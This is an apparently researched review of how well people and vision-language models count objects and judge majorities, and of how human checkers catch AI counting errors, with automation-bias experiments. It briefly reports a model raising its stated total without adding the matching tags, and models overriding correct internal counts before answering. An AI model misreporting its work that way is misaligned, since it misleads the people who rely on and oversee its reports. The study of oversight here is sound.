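If dark adult seals and pale pups are spread over the same area of a beach, a checker might overestimate the number of pups. The checker would then be more likely to accept a false claim that most of the seals are pups than a false claim that most are adults.

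Dot size made no difference in the experiment by Pietroski and colleagues, but the dots of the more numerous colour were, on average, either the same size as the others or smaller. The experiment did not test the case that Lee and Cho's students found hardest, in which the more numerous colour has larger dots on average.

*Effects of perceptual variables on numerosity comparison in 5–6-year-olds and adults* (Tokita and Ishiguchi, 2013) measured how far such effects shift people's judgements. When one group's dots were twice as large as the other's, both adults and children became less precise and more biased. Children judged 12 large dots to be as numerous as about 11.6 small ones. This shift is less than 4%, so it would matter mainly when the groups are close in number.

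Spreading a group over a larger area also made adults' and children's judgments less precise and more biased. Lee and Cho note that people usually do better when the more numerous group takes up more space, so they kept the spread constant. If 45 pale seals are scattered along a beach and 55 dark ones lie close together, a checker may therefore think the pale seals are in the majority.

How precisely people judge a majority can depend more on the property that separates the groups than on the groups' size or spread. *Discrimination of numerical proportions*, a comparison of statistical models, discusses an earlier experiment by Tokita and Ishiguchi with displays of 100 elements. People judged whether there were more red or green dots as precisely as if they had used 69 of the 100 elements. The same people judged whether there were more parallel or converging lines no better than if they had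 used two.

With 55 dark and 45 pale seals, someone who judged the majority colour from two animals, guessing when their colours differed, would be right only 55% of the time. A checker may do almost as badly on a claim that most of the seals face the sea, if a seal's direction is as hard to see at a glance as a line's. Researchers would have to measure this before applying results for coloured dots to such a claim.

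### Stating the percentage of one colour

In other experiments, people had to state a percentage. Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum (1990), in *Judgments of Proportions*, showed people squares filled with black and white dots. In separate tasks, participants judged the percentage of white dots, the percentage of black dots, the ratio of black to white dots, and the difference between the numbers of black and white dots.

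Participants overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones. Many other experiments on proportions have found the same pattern, although some have found the reverse. Varey and colleagues also found that the size of the bias depended on which shares people had seen during the experiment. A checker who normally sees beaches with few dark seals might therefore judge the same photograph differently from one who sees beaches with widely varying proportions of them.

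In 1990, Spence proposed a formula for this bias. If x is the true share, the average estimate y is:

y = x^β / ( x^β + (1 − x)^β )

The exponent β describes the person's bias. If β is 1, estimates are correct on average. If it is below 1, the person overestimates shares below 50% and underestimates shares above 50%. The pattern is reversed if β is above 1. The formula follows from Stevens's power law, which says that the perceived size of a quantity grows as a power of its true size. If people perceive the sizes of the two groups as n₁^β and n₂^β and work out the share from those, their estimates follow Spence's formula.

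Under the formula, a true ratio r looks like r^β. The ratio of 55 dark seals to 45 pale ones is 1.22, and with an invented β of 0.8 it looks like 1.17. That corresponds to a dark share of 1.17/2.17, or 54%, one percentage point too low.

| True share | Average estimate, β = 0.8 | Average estimate, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 53% |
| 75% | 71% | 66% |
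| 90% | 85% | 79% |

On this model, the bias never turns a majority into a minority, because a ratio above 1 stays above 1. Its effect on percentage claims depends on the true share. For a checker with w = 0.15 and β = 0.8, the bias at 55% is about one point, which is small compared with the random error of about five points. At 90%, the bias is almost five points and the random error only about two. The checker would usually think that a correct claim of 90% was too high, and might accept a wrong claim of 85%.

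Hollands and Dyre extended the formula in 2000 to people who use additional reference points, such as the halfway mark. The bias then repeats on each side of that mark, which can change whether people overestimate or underestimate proportions near 50%. For example, 55% is a tenth of the way from 50% to 100%. A person who uses the halfway mark and has a β of 0.8 would perceive it as about 15% of the way and estimate 57%. Using the formula to predict whether a checker will overestimate or underestimate a narrow majority therefore requires knowing the checker's reference points.

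Participants in these experiments estimated a percentage themselves, whereas a checker decides whether a given percentage fits the picture. The bias may be smaller in that task if the checker has seen many pictures with known percentages. A simple precaution is to put reference pictures with known shares of 80%, 90% and 95% beside the photograph, so the checker can compare pictures instead of turning an impression into a number.

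### Looking for longer than a flash

The dots in the comparison and majority experiments appeared for 0.15 to 1.6 seconds so that people had to estimate, but someone checking an AI's report can usually keep looking. Displays in the first "most" experiment had at most 34 dots, which a person could count in about 12 seconds at the speed Li and colleagues measured. The high error rates for such small groups would therefore not apply to a checker who took the time to count.

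A somewhat longer glance may help much less. Guillaume and Van Rinsveld found that studies using Panamath gave similar Weber fractions even though they differed in details such as how long the dots were visible. A checker with half a minute to look at a photograph of several hundred seals may still need to estimate, and the ratio should then still affect accuracy.

Photographs also pose problems that the displays avoided, because seals overlap, lie in shadow and vary in shade, whereas every dot was fully visible and had a clear colour. If the checker mistakes a tenth of the dark seals for pale ones and a tenth of the pale ones for dark, a true split of 55 dark to 45 pale looks like 54 to 46. If the checker makes only the first mistake, the split looks like 49.5 to 50.5, so pale seals appear to be the majority even if the checker counts every animal.

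## Experiments on how accurately people count and estimate numbers

A checker with enough time can count the objects instead of estimating them. Estimates of large numbers tend to be too low, and seeing a single picture labelled with a number can shift them. Full counts are usually exact when every object is clearly visible, but people often disagree on the count when objects are crowded or malformed. Nobody in the experiments below saw an AI's count, so any conclusion about how well people check one is an inference.

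### Large numbers look smaller than they are

Yeo, Wilkey and Price (2019), in *Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities*, review experiments in which people estimated the number of dots in a display. Participants usually underestimated, especially when there were many dots. *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions* describes a display of 40 dots that can look like far fewer. The underestimation persists when researchers change other features of a display, so dot size, density or contrast alone cannot easily explain it.

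When people underestimate, their average estimate for n objects often follows a power law, a·n^b, with b below 1. For example, a hypothetical checker who judges 10 objects correctly and has a b of 0.9 would, on average, estimate 43 for 50 objects, 79 for 100 and 148 for 200. If an image showed 100 seals, a correct report of 100 would seem too high to this checker, and a wrong report of 80 would seem right.

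Like people, AI detectors can undercount. Yue and Vance found that the detectors they used missed many objects in dense crowds. A detector's low count may therefore match a checker's low estimate even though both are wrong.

### One labelled picture can shift later estimates

In 2008, Izard and Dehaene tested whether a reference picture changes people's estimates. According to Yeo and colleagues, adults first saw a set of dots labeled "30". The set actually had 25, 30 or 39 dots, depending on the session. Participants then estimated the number of dots in new displays, which had between 9 and 100.

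People who had seen 25 dots labelled "30" gave higher estimates, and people who had seen 39 dots labelled "30" gave lower ones. Estimates shifted across the whole range, not only for displays of about 30 dots.

Izard and Dehaene proposed that people estimate in two steps. A person first forms an impression of how many dots there are, then uses a mental scale to turn it into a number. A misleading label stretches or shifts the scale but doesn't change the impression. The adaptation that Benedetto and colleagues measured instead changes the impression itself and requires no label.

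If this account is right, a false label should do little harm to majority judgements, because a checker can compare rough impressions of how many dark and pale seals there are without turning either into a number.

Being told a number can shift people's estimates, even if they haven't seen a labelled picture. In 2013, Sullivan and Barner told adults that the largest set in a series would have 75, 375 or 750 dots, when it had 350. Most participants' estimates shifted towards the false maximum. The effect was weak for 8 and 12 dots and stronger from 20 dots upwards, perhaps because people have more experience of connecting small sets with their exact numbers.

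People differ in how strongly they respond. Sullivan and Barner saw estimates shift in 70% to 90% of adults, and the smallest number affected varied between people from 8 to 180. Yeo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 71 students and a maximum that was too high. Students whose first estimates were less consistent tended to shift more. The shifts also did not cover one continuous range of numbers in each student, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people estimate using a single scale that stretches evenly.

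### How an AI's count could recalibrate a checker

An AI's count beside a photograph is also a label on a picture, so it could change a checker's estimates in the same way. This is an inference from the experiments with dots.

Suppose an AI misses a fifth of the seals on every beach, so it reports 100 where there are 125. A checker who has seen many of these reports may come to judge 125 seals as 100. Suppose also that the checker has a Weber fraction of 0.15 and rejects the report if the beach seems to hold more than 112.5 seals, halfway between the two numbers. The checker would accept the wrong report 25% of the time if their sense of scale were accurate, but 80% of the time if it had fully adjusted to the AI's reports.

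An AI's counting errors are dangerous when they always go in the same direction. If its counts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a checker would still learn roughly the right scale from its reports, and could even overcome the usual tendency to underestimate.

A checker might resist the AI's label because the job is to doubt it, whereas Izard and Dehaene's participants were not warned to doubt the label they were given. But those participants saw only one reference display per session, and a checker may see hundreds of AI counts. Sullivan and Barner's participants adjusted their estimates after only a statement about the largest set.

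Showing checkers photographs with reliable counts could protect them from learning an AI's counting errors, but the timing may matter. In a later session, Izard and Dehaene gave each participant a second reference display with the same label as the first. People lowered their estimates if the second display had more dots than the first, but did not raise them if it had fewer. A checker who has learned to underestimate from an AI that misses objects may therefore not recover after seeing correctly labelled photographs, so it would be safer to show these before the checker starts work.

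### Counting objects that are easy to tell apart

*CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people count when they have plenty of time and the objects are clear. The researchers made short videos, each with 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of a single colour on a white background. The objects stood still and apart while the camera turned.

Twenty volunteers each counted the objects in 104 videos. They viewed ten frames from each video and could pause, go back and take as long as they liked. Some objects moved in and out of view as the camera turned, so the volunteers had to avoid missing them or counting them twice.

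On average, 90.8% of the volunteers' answers were exact, and 98.8% were within 10% of the true number. The least accurate volunteer was exact 71% of the time, and two volunteers made no mistakes. The best of the sixteen AI models tested on the same frames was exact 26.9% of the time, although the models could not go back and look again.

People's accuracy fell as the number of objects grew, from about 99% for the smallest sets to 92% for 20 objects, 85% for 40 and 74% for 50. For 20 or more objects, this works out to roughly a 0.4% to 0.6% chance of error per object. At that rate, a person would count 200 clearly visible objects exactly right only 30% to 45% of the time. This is an extrapolation, and fatigue could make the real figure lower.

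Miscounts of this kind mainly lead checkers to reject correct claims. A checker who counts 50 objects and rejects any AI count that differs from their own would reject about 26% of correct claims. The checker would accept a wrong claim only if they miscounted and got the same wrong number as the AI, which is much less likely.

Allowing a margin removes most of these false rejections. If the volunteers had been checking correct claims and had accepted any number within 10% of the truth as a match, they would have rejected only about 1% of those claims. But with this margin, checkers would also accept many wrong claims that are off by less than 10%.

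### Counting crowds that are hard to separate

People agree much less on counts when the boundaries between objects are unclear. In eight studies by Yue and Vance, online workers counted the objects in 3,088 generated pictures without knowing how many the prompt had asked for. They could zoom in, mark a picture as uncertain or report that it contained none of the named objects.

When the first two counts of a picture differed, the median of three counts became the final count. Using the median limits the error caused by a worker who misunderstands the picture. If one worker answers 0 and the others answer 20 and 21, the final count is 20, whereas the average would be about 14.

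The first two counts matched for 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the study. To test whether the workers were careless, Yue and Vance mixed in composite pictures assembled from a known number of objects. Workers counted 83% to 100% of these exactly, depending on the round. Because workers counted clear pictures reliably, the researchers attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous crowds rather than to counting itself.

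Differences between image generators support this explanation. The first two counts agreed on 82% of pictures from Qwen-Image, and still agreed on 66% of those whose prompts asked for 25 or 30 objects. For SDXL, an older model, they agreed on only 24% of pictures whose prompts asked for 12 to 30 objects.

A regular layout makes objects easier to count, but people's counts still often differ. Yue and Vance had one model generate some of its pictures from a grid of objects. Where the grid had complete rows, the first two counts agreed on 59% of pictures, compared with 44% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of objects and 94% for composites. Malformed objects can evidently be hard to count even in neat rows.

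Yue and Vance estimated how reliable a single count is by fitting a statistical model that sorts pictures into easy and hard ones. For a picture of 12 objects, the chance of an exact count is 85% if the picture is easy and 21% if it is hard. A hard picture also has a 33% chance of a count that is off by one. The share of 12-object pictures that are hard ranges from 2% for Qwen-Image to 86% for SDXL. These are estimates, because nobody knows the true number of objects in an ambiguous picture.

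A checker would therefore benefit from knowing how easy the objects in a picture are to count. Twelve seals lying apart on sand are probably easy to count, so a mismatch between the checker's count and the AI's is worth taking seriously. If the seals are piled on top of each other, a mismatch may only mean that they are hard to count.

Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, found that agreement between people's counts weakens further in larger crowds of objects. Three people independently counted the objects in each of 14,400 generated images. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

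| Number of objects in the prompt | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.82 |
| 26–50 | 0.58 |
| 76–100 | 0.33 |

Wadhwa and colleagues give no separate figure for 51 to 75 objects. The annotators had rules for difficult cases, such as counting an object at the edge of the image only if it was clearly distinct, but their agreement was still low for the images with the most objects. The researchers advise caution with results above 50 objects.

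In its usual form, kappa treats counts of 99 and 100 as disagreeing just as much as counts of 50 and 100, so people may have agreed on the approximate size of a crowd even when they disagreed on the exact number. Generated crowds also contain merged and half-formed bodies that a camera would not produce, so the limit of 50 may not hold for photographs.

### How long a count takes

Li and colleagues found that people counting by eye took about two seconds for ten dots and 0.36 seconds for each additional dot. This rate can be extrapolated to larger sets.

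Clicking on objects is slower. Yue and Vance paid workers $0.10 per picture, or about $12 to $38 an hour, so each picture took roughly 9 to 30 seconds. Assuming an average of about ten objects per picture, workers spent one to three seconds per object, including the time to read the task and answer a question about what the objects looked like.

| Objects to count | By eye | By clicking on each object |
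|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 seconds | 10 to 30 seconds |
| 50 | 16 seconds | 1 to 2½ minutes |
| 200 | 70 seconds | 3 to 10 minutes |

The figures for 50 and 200 objects assume that the time per object stays constant. That assumption is less realistic for counting by eye than for clicking, which marks the objects already counted.

### When another count helps

A second count helps most when the objects are clear and people make different mistakes. In an experiment by Chapus and colleagues, individual volunteers were wrong 9% of the time, but the most common answer among the twenty volunteers was correct for every video. Having twenty people check a count takes a lot of work, but two or three can achieve much of the benefit.

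With 50 clear objects, a single count is exact 74% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the middle of three counts would be exact about 91% of the time. For a hard picture, where a single count is exact 21% of the time, the same calculation gives only 31%.

A manager can save work by accepting the AI's number as soon as one person's count matches it, and asking for another count only when the first one differs. The table shows how often this rule would reject a correct claim if people's errors are independent.

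| Maximum number of human counts | 50 clear objects | 12 objects in a hard picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 62% |
| 3 | 2% | 49% |

Each extra count also makes the manager more likely to accept a wrong claim. Suppose the AI is off by one, and each person has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. Under this rule, the manager would accept the wrong claim 10% of the time with one count, 19% with two and 27% with three. If false acceptances are a serious problem, the manager could require two matching human counts before accepting a claim.

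When two people's counts of an ambiguous crowd differ, a third count often doesn't resolve the disagreement. In Yue and Vance's studies, the third count matched one of the first two in only about half of these cases. In the others, three people gave three different numbers. A clearer photograph, or a rule about which objects to include, would probably help more than a fourth count.

Extra counts do not correct errors that everyone shares. If a pup is completely hidden behind its mother, everyone counting from that photograph will miss it, and their agreement will make the wrong total look reliable. The same happens if the instructions lead everyone to leave out animals in the water.

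Quick estimates also share an error, because most people underestimate large numbers. If nine checkers like the one with a b of 0.9 glanced at 100 seals, averaging their answers would cut the random scatter to a third, but the average would still be about 79.

Checkers who work with the same AI may also pick up its mistakes. If its reports have taught two people to see 125 seals as "100", the second person's estimate adds little to the first. Checkers can reduce this risk by recording a full count before they see the AI's number, but that does not help if they and the AI have trouble with the same objects. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, detectors become less reliable in the crowded scenes where people also disagree more. A person and an AI may then miss the same half-hidden seal, and a photograph from another angle is more likely to reveal it than a recount of the original photograph.

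## Tests of AI systems: the errors a checker has to catch

How much a person's recount adds depends on which mistakes the AI makes. In recent tests, vision-language models missed objects in crowded images, included objects that only resembled the ones in the question, and sometimes gave the usual number for an object instead of the number in the picture. These tests measured AI systems and, in one case, people counting on their own. None of them had people check an AI's answer, so any conclusion about checkers is an inference.

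### How far models can count without a mistake

Jia and colleagues tested nine models on 682 images: dot displays, photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and photographs of 8 to 80 objects. For each model they worked out a counting range, the largest number of dots up to which at least 80% of its answers stayed exactly right. They then had the models mark the objects and counted the errors per 100 objects.

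| Model | Counting range (dots) | Exact, 2–10 objects | Exact, 8–80 objects | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% | 78 | 8 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% | 31 | 30 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71% | 23% | 28 | 4 | 21 |
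| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% | 79 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% | 47 | 11 | 45 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% | 47 | 10 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% | 69 | 3 | 53 |

Some of the ranges are rough because the researchers had few images for each number of dots. Claude Sonnet 5's range could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's anywhere from 50 to 200.

A model that can count many dots exactly may still miscount objects in photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact count for all 50 dot displays that every model saw, which had up to 60 dots, but for only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Its accuracy was 70% for photographs with up to 25 objects and 22.5% for those with 61 to 80. When there were more objects than they could count reliably, all the models mostly reported too few.

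The 52% is the best result in this study, not the best any AI can achieve. Jia and colleagues did not test the newest flagship models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. They also ran the models they did test at low reasoning effort, which limits how much work a model does before it answers.

### Missed, repeated and imaginary objects

To obtain the marks, the researchers let each model place numbered tags on the image. The software drew the tags, returned the tagged image and prompted the model to look for mistakes. The software could not recognise objects, so the model alone determined where each tag went.

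A program then compared the tags with the ground truth, a point at the centre of each object. It paired tags and points one to one so that the total distance was as small as possible, and rejected any pair that was too far apart, usually by more than half the typical distance between neighbouring objects. An object without a matching tag counted as an omission. A leftover tag counted as a duplicate if it was close to a tagged object, and as a phantom otherwise.

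In crowded photographs, the models that placed tags precisely mostly failed by missing objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged about four twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and tagged about two twice. Their second most common error was phantoms, which are tags placed on nothing. Less precise models produced many more phantoms, and Grok 4.5 produced as many as there were objects, so phantoms were the most common error across the whole study.

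A checker should therefore look mainly for untagged objects if the model is precise, meaning that it rarely tags objects that aren't there. If the model is imprecise, going through the tags would also expose many such errors.

Some of the errors in the table would not bother a person. For example, the program can score a tag on the tail of a long animal as both a phantom and an omission because the tag is too far from the animal's centre. When the researchers raised the distance limit by half, Gemini 3.1 Pro's omissions fell from 22 to 16 per 100 objects and its phantoms fell from 22 to 14.

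Errors of different kinds can also cancel out. Gemini 3.1 Pro first reported 32 logs in a photograph of 46. After three rounds of tagging it reported 46, which was correct, but it had missed two logs, tagged one twice and placed one tag on nothing.

Prompting a model to check its own tags does not replace a human check. When a prompt asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether any object still lacked a tag, the model was exact on 40% of images, compared with 45.5% without the prompt. It sometimes responded by raising its total without adding tags, and when it did, it was right only 17% of the time.

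To test whether a model's answer depends on its tags, the researchers secretly removed a correct tag after the first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of runs, and its final answer usually equalled the number of visible tags. GPT-5 mini replaced it in 33% of runs. Checking the tags is probably least useful for Grok 4.5, whose reported count matched the number of tags least often.

Asking for the same count twice is also a weak test. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer for an image and its mirror image in 68% of cases, but was right on only 32% of the originals and 27% of the mirrored versions. It therefore gave the same wrong answer both times on at least 40% of the images.

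### Which questions cause the most errors

In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) asked more than 20 models 2,480 questions of 20 types. The table shows exact accuracy on some of these types for an older and a newer model from the same developer. The newer model averaged 75% over the whole test, and the highest average was 77%.

| What the model has to count | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
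| Objects of one kind | 81% | 91% |
| Objects of one colour | 72% | 86% |
| Objects inside a marked region | 64% | 76% |
| How many more of one kind than of another | 51% | 70% |
| Objects seen from above | 24% | 79% |
| Partly hidden objects | 58% | 64% |
| Very small objects | 44% | 58% |
| Real objects among look-alikes | 67% | 78% |
| Objects that are absent (the answer is zero) | 95% | 91% |
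| Parts in an unusual number, such as a cat's three legs | 37% | 48% |
| Densely packed symbols | 1% | 9% |

Accuracy improved most on aerial images between the two models, while dense displays stayed very hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on dense displays, was exactly right on 49% of them. Another 30% of its answers were wrong but within 5% of the true number, and 18% were off by more than 10%. If a user can accept an error of 5%, the checker has to find the roughly one in five answers that are further off.

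More reasoning helps. Six Qwen3.5 models gained between 11 and 15 percentage points when Deng and colleagues let them reason at length before answering.

Stronger models can do worse than weaker ones on some questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest of all the models on questions about absent objects, failing to answer "zero" in about 45% of cases, while several small, older models failed in only about 5%. A checker can easily reject a claim that a photograph shows three boats when it shows none, but only by looking for the boats.

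Objects similar to the requested ones can also make a count too high. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity*, Liu, Wu and Xie (2026) built scenes that mix the requested objects with others of a different colour, size or type. Both general vision-language models and specialised counting models often counted the wrong set. They argue that this is partly because requests are often ambiguous, and a model may then count whichever group stands out most.

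This kind of error matters for proportions, since an AI that reports the share of dark seals has to count one colour among another. Jia and colleagues tested models on displays of 6 to 30 red dots mixed with an equal number of blue ones. The share of displays on which a model counted the red dots exactly ranged from 25% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was small, with at most 16 displays per model.

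Models also make errors by relying on what is typical of an object. In 2025, Vo and colleagues gave models pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as animals with an extra leg, and the models often reported the usual number. HoloCount later tested the same weakness with generated images of animals, such as a lobster with one claw. Many models answered only 20% to 40% of these questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%. The two tests used different images and models, so the results do not show how much the problem has shrunk.

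A cat has so few legs that a checker can see how many there are without counting, so a checker who looked would probably notice a missing one. But the checker may expect four legs and not look. This risk is lower for counts of seals on a beach, because there is no usual number of seals to expect.

### A correct count inside a wrong answer

An AI may report a wrong number even though its internal state contains the right one. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four models counting one to nine objects. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numerical values that the models computed between receiving an image and answering. One set of probes learned to predict the true count, another the model's answer, and a third whether the answer was wrong.

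Most types of probe recovered the true count well, including on images not used in training. These probes succeeded at earlier stages of the computation than probes for the model's answer, which suggests that the models lose or override some correct counts before answering.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also shifted one model's internal values away from the number it had reported and towards the true one. On one set of images, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while shifts in random directions did not help. This shows that the probes had found something that influences the answer, but the procedure cannot correct an AI in practice because it needs the true count to choose the direction.

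When a probe predicted an error, El-Shangiti and colleagues told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. On photographs with up to nine objects, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 80% to 89%. Asking again about every image worked as well for that model, but on one set of drawings it lowered a weaker model's accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%. A checker who asks an AI to reconsider may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The checker cannot use the probe to avoid this without access to the model's internal values.

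The four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers changed the internal values of only one of them. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar signs in other open models. Probes could read the number of objects from early stages of image processing, and differences in the models' accuracy were linked mainly to the part that produces language.

### Comparing two groups

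An AI can miscount both groups and still name the right majority, so it should be more accurate on majorities than on exact counts. HoloCount tests models on how many more objects of one kind than another are in a picture. If a picture shows 12 apples and 8 oranges and the model answers "five more apples", the answer is scored as wrong, although a claim that most of the fruits are apples would be correct.

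Earlier researchers trained neural networks specifically to answer majority questions. Kuhnle and Copestake reported in 2018 that, like people, a network judged "most" less accurately as the two groups became closer in number. In 2019, O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld trained two kinds of network on Pietroski and colleagues' yellow and blue dots, and accuracy again depended on the ratio between the two colors. Those networks learned a single task, and current models may compare groups differently.

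Fu and colleagues tested seven models on 10,800 generated images, asking for the number of objects in one group rather than a comparison between groups. The images showed between 1 and 100 objects, and the models chose from a list of 12 numbers. The options above four differed from their neighbours by about 45%, so a model could choose correctly with only a rough idea of the number. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 84%. When an image showed many objects, the models tended to choose too low a number.

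The standard formula gives a rough estimate of how often a modern AI might get a majority wrong. If the AI counted dark and pale seals separately, with a random error of about 10% in each count, it would get the majority wrong in about 8% of photographs with 55 dark seals and 45 pale ones. An error of 10% is roughly how much the answers of Gemini 3.7 Flash scatter on photographs with 61 to 80 objects.

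A checker with w = 0.15 who only glances at these photographs is wrong 17% of the time, about twice as often as the AI. If their errors were independent, the checker and the AI would disagree on about 22% of the photographs. The AI would be right in 70% of those cases, so a disagreement would be a reason to count the seals but not to reject the claim.

### Whether people and AI fail on the same images

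The result of that calculation is worse for the checker if the AI errs on the same photographs that people misjudge. There is some reason to expect this, since both people and AI models count less accurately as the number of objects grows, and both tend to report too few in large crowds. Jia and colleagues cite Budny and colleagues (2025), who found that models failed more often on tasks whose step-by-step demands also slow people down.

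But models also fail where people should find counting easy. El-Shangiti and colleagues used drawings with at most nine separate objects, and the weakest model they tested got about three quarters of them wrong. Regular rows help people count, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, when it answered without tags, was exact on 51% of displays with regular rows and 67% of those with clusters. Fu and colleagues found that packing objects more closely did not change the accuracy of the better models, whereas spacing does affect how people compare dots.

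In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) had five people and 40 AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, answer the same 4,595 questions about 546 photographs. The photographs contain mirrors and glass, so one cat may appear twice. For each kind of object, there are about seven questions, such as how many cats are visible in total, how many real cats there are, and how many real cats appear both directly and in a mirror.

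| | Average error, visible objects | Average error, real objects | Groups with every answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.04 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.7 | 2.0 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3% |

The average number of visible objects was about 11, so an error of three is large. The 13% for Gemini 3.7 Flash was the highest of any model.

Gemini 3.7 Flash made at least one mistake in about 87% of the groups, and an average person did so in 4%. Even if every human mistake fell in a group where the model also failed, the person would have answered every question correctly in at least 95% of the groups where the model failed. For images like these, a person who answers the questions independently could therefore catch almost all of the AI's failures.

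People's large advantage over AI models may not hold for harder images. Lu and colleagues chose photographs in which a person can count the objects accurately by looking carefully, which favours people, and left out crowds that different people count differently. People also did far better than AI models on CountVideoBench, but its objects were clearly separated too.

A glance, however, can reveal only errors that are large compared with the number of objects. The next table applies the formula for count claims to photographs with 61 to 80 objects from the test by Jia and colleagues. It assumes a checker with w = 0.15 and about 70 objects in every photograph, and uses the average error of each model's wrong answers.

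| Model | Exact answers | Average error when wrong | Checker's accuracy at a glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 18% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5% | 30% | 84% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate of the three models, makes the errors that are hardest to see. A person glancing at the image would catch many of Qwen3-VL-8B's mistakes but would do only moderately better than guessing with Gemini's.

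The benefit would shrink further if the images that are hard for the AI were also hard for the checker. In an invented example, an AI counts objects in 500 easy photographs and 500 hard ones, and gets 50 of the easy ones and 250 of the hard ones wrong. A checker catches 90% of wrong counts in easy photographs and 60% in hard ones, an average of 75%. But most of the AI's errors are in the hard photographs, so the checker catches only 195 of the 300 errors, or 65%.

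Average scores cannot show how strong this effect is in real crowds, where both people and AI models make many mistakes. To measure it, researchers would have to record the AI's count and a person's independent count for each image, then compare the person's error rate on images the AI got wrong with their error rate on images it got right.

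## Experiments in which people see the AI's answer

A checker usually sees the AI's answer while looking at the image, so the checker's judgement is not independent of the AI's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer without enough scrutiny. Researchers have measured it for both majorities and counts, but in most of these experiments they had prepared the "AI" answers in advance.

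### Judging a majority with the AI's label in view

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify pictures of simulated tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants had to call a sample positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, and the other half if it contained more light cells. The more common type of cell made up 80%, 70% or 60% of the grid, giving ratios of 4, 2.3 and 1.5 to 1.

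Some participants worked alone. Others saw the word "positive" or "negative" above each picture, presented as an AI's recommendation. This label amounted to a majority claim, and participants who gave the same answer in effect accepted it. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often people misjudged those ten pictures.

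| Experiment | Without AI | With the AI's wrong label | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (169 students) | 6% | about 20% | not tested |
| 2 (199 people online) | 6% | 35% | 18% |
| 3 (197 people online) | 7% | 37% | 33% |

The task was easy, but people still accepted up to about a third of the AI's wrong claims. Its correct labels helped slightly. On pictures with 60% dark cells, which the AI labelled correctly, participants with AI made errors 1% of the time or less, compared with 2% to 4% for those without it. But in the second experiment, participants with AI made about 3.5 errors in 60 pictures, compared with 0.8 for those without it.

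Participants in the second experiment differed greatly in how often they accepted wrong labels. The standard deviation between people was 39 percentage points, whereas chance alone would have produced about 15 if everyone had a 35% chance of accepting each wrong label. Some participants must therefore have accepted most of the wrong labels, and others few or none.

Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, and 81% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors. They accepted wrong labels about as often as participants in the second experiment, where the AI was wrong on a sixth of the pictures and 58% of those who had used it noticed errors.

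### How the ratio might matter when the AI is wrong

The AI was wrong only at a ratio of 1.5, so the experiments do not show how often people would accept wrong claims about narrower or wider majorities. A simple model, in which people copy the AI on some pictures and judge the rest for themselves, gives a rough idea. An error rate of 6% without AI corresponds to a Weber fraction of about 0.18. People with this precision would have to copy the AI on about 31% of pictures to accept 35% of wrong labels.

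| Share of the larger group | Errors without AI | Wrong claims accepted with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 1% | 31% |
| 60% | 6% | 35% |
| 55% | 22% | 46% |
| 52% | 38% | 57% |

In the model, people copy the AI equally often at every ratio. In practice they probably copy it less when the majority is obvious and more when it is narrow, so the first figure in the last column is likely too high and the last two too low. For the beach with 55 dark and 45 pale seals, a checker like this would accept the wrong claim "most are pale" nearly half the time.

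### When people repeat the AI's mistakes on their own

Participants continued to make the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. In the second experiment, their error rate on the pictures the AI had mislabelled fell from 35% to 18%, still well above the 5% rate among people who had never used it. In the third experiment, the error rate barely fell.

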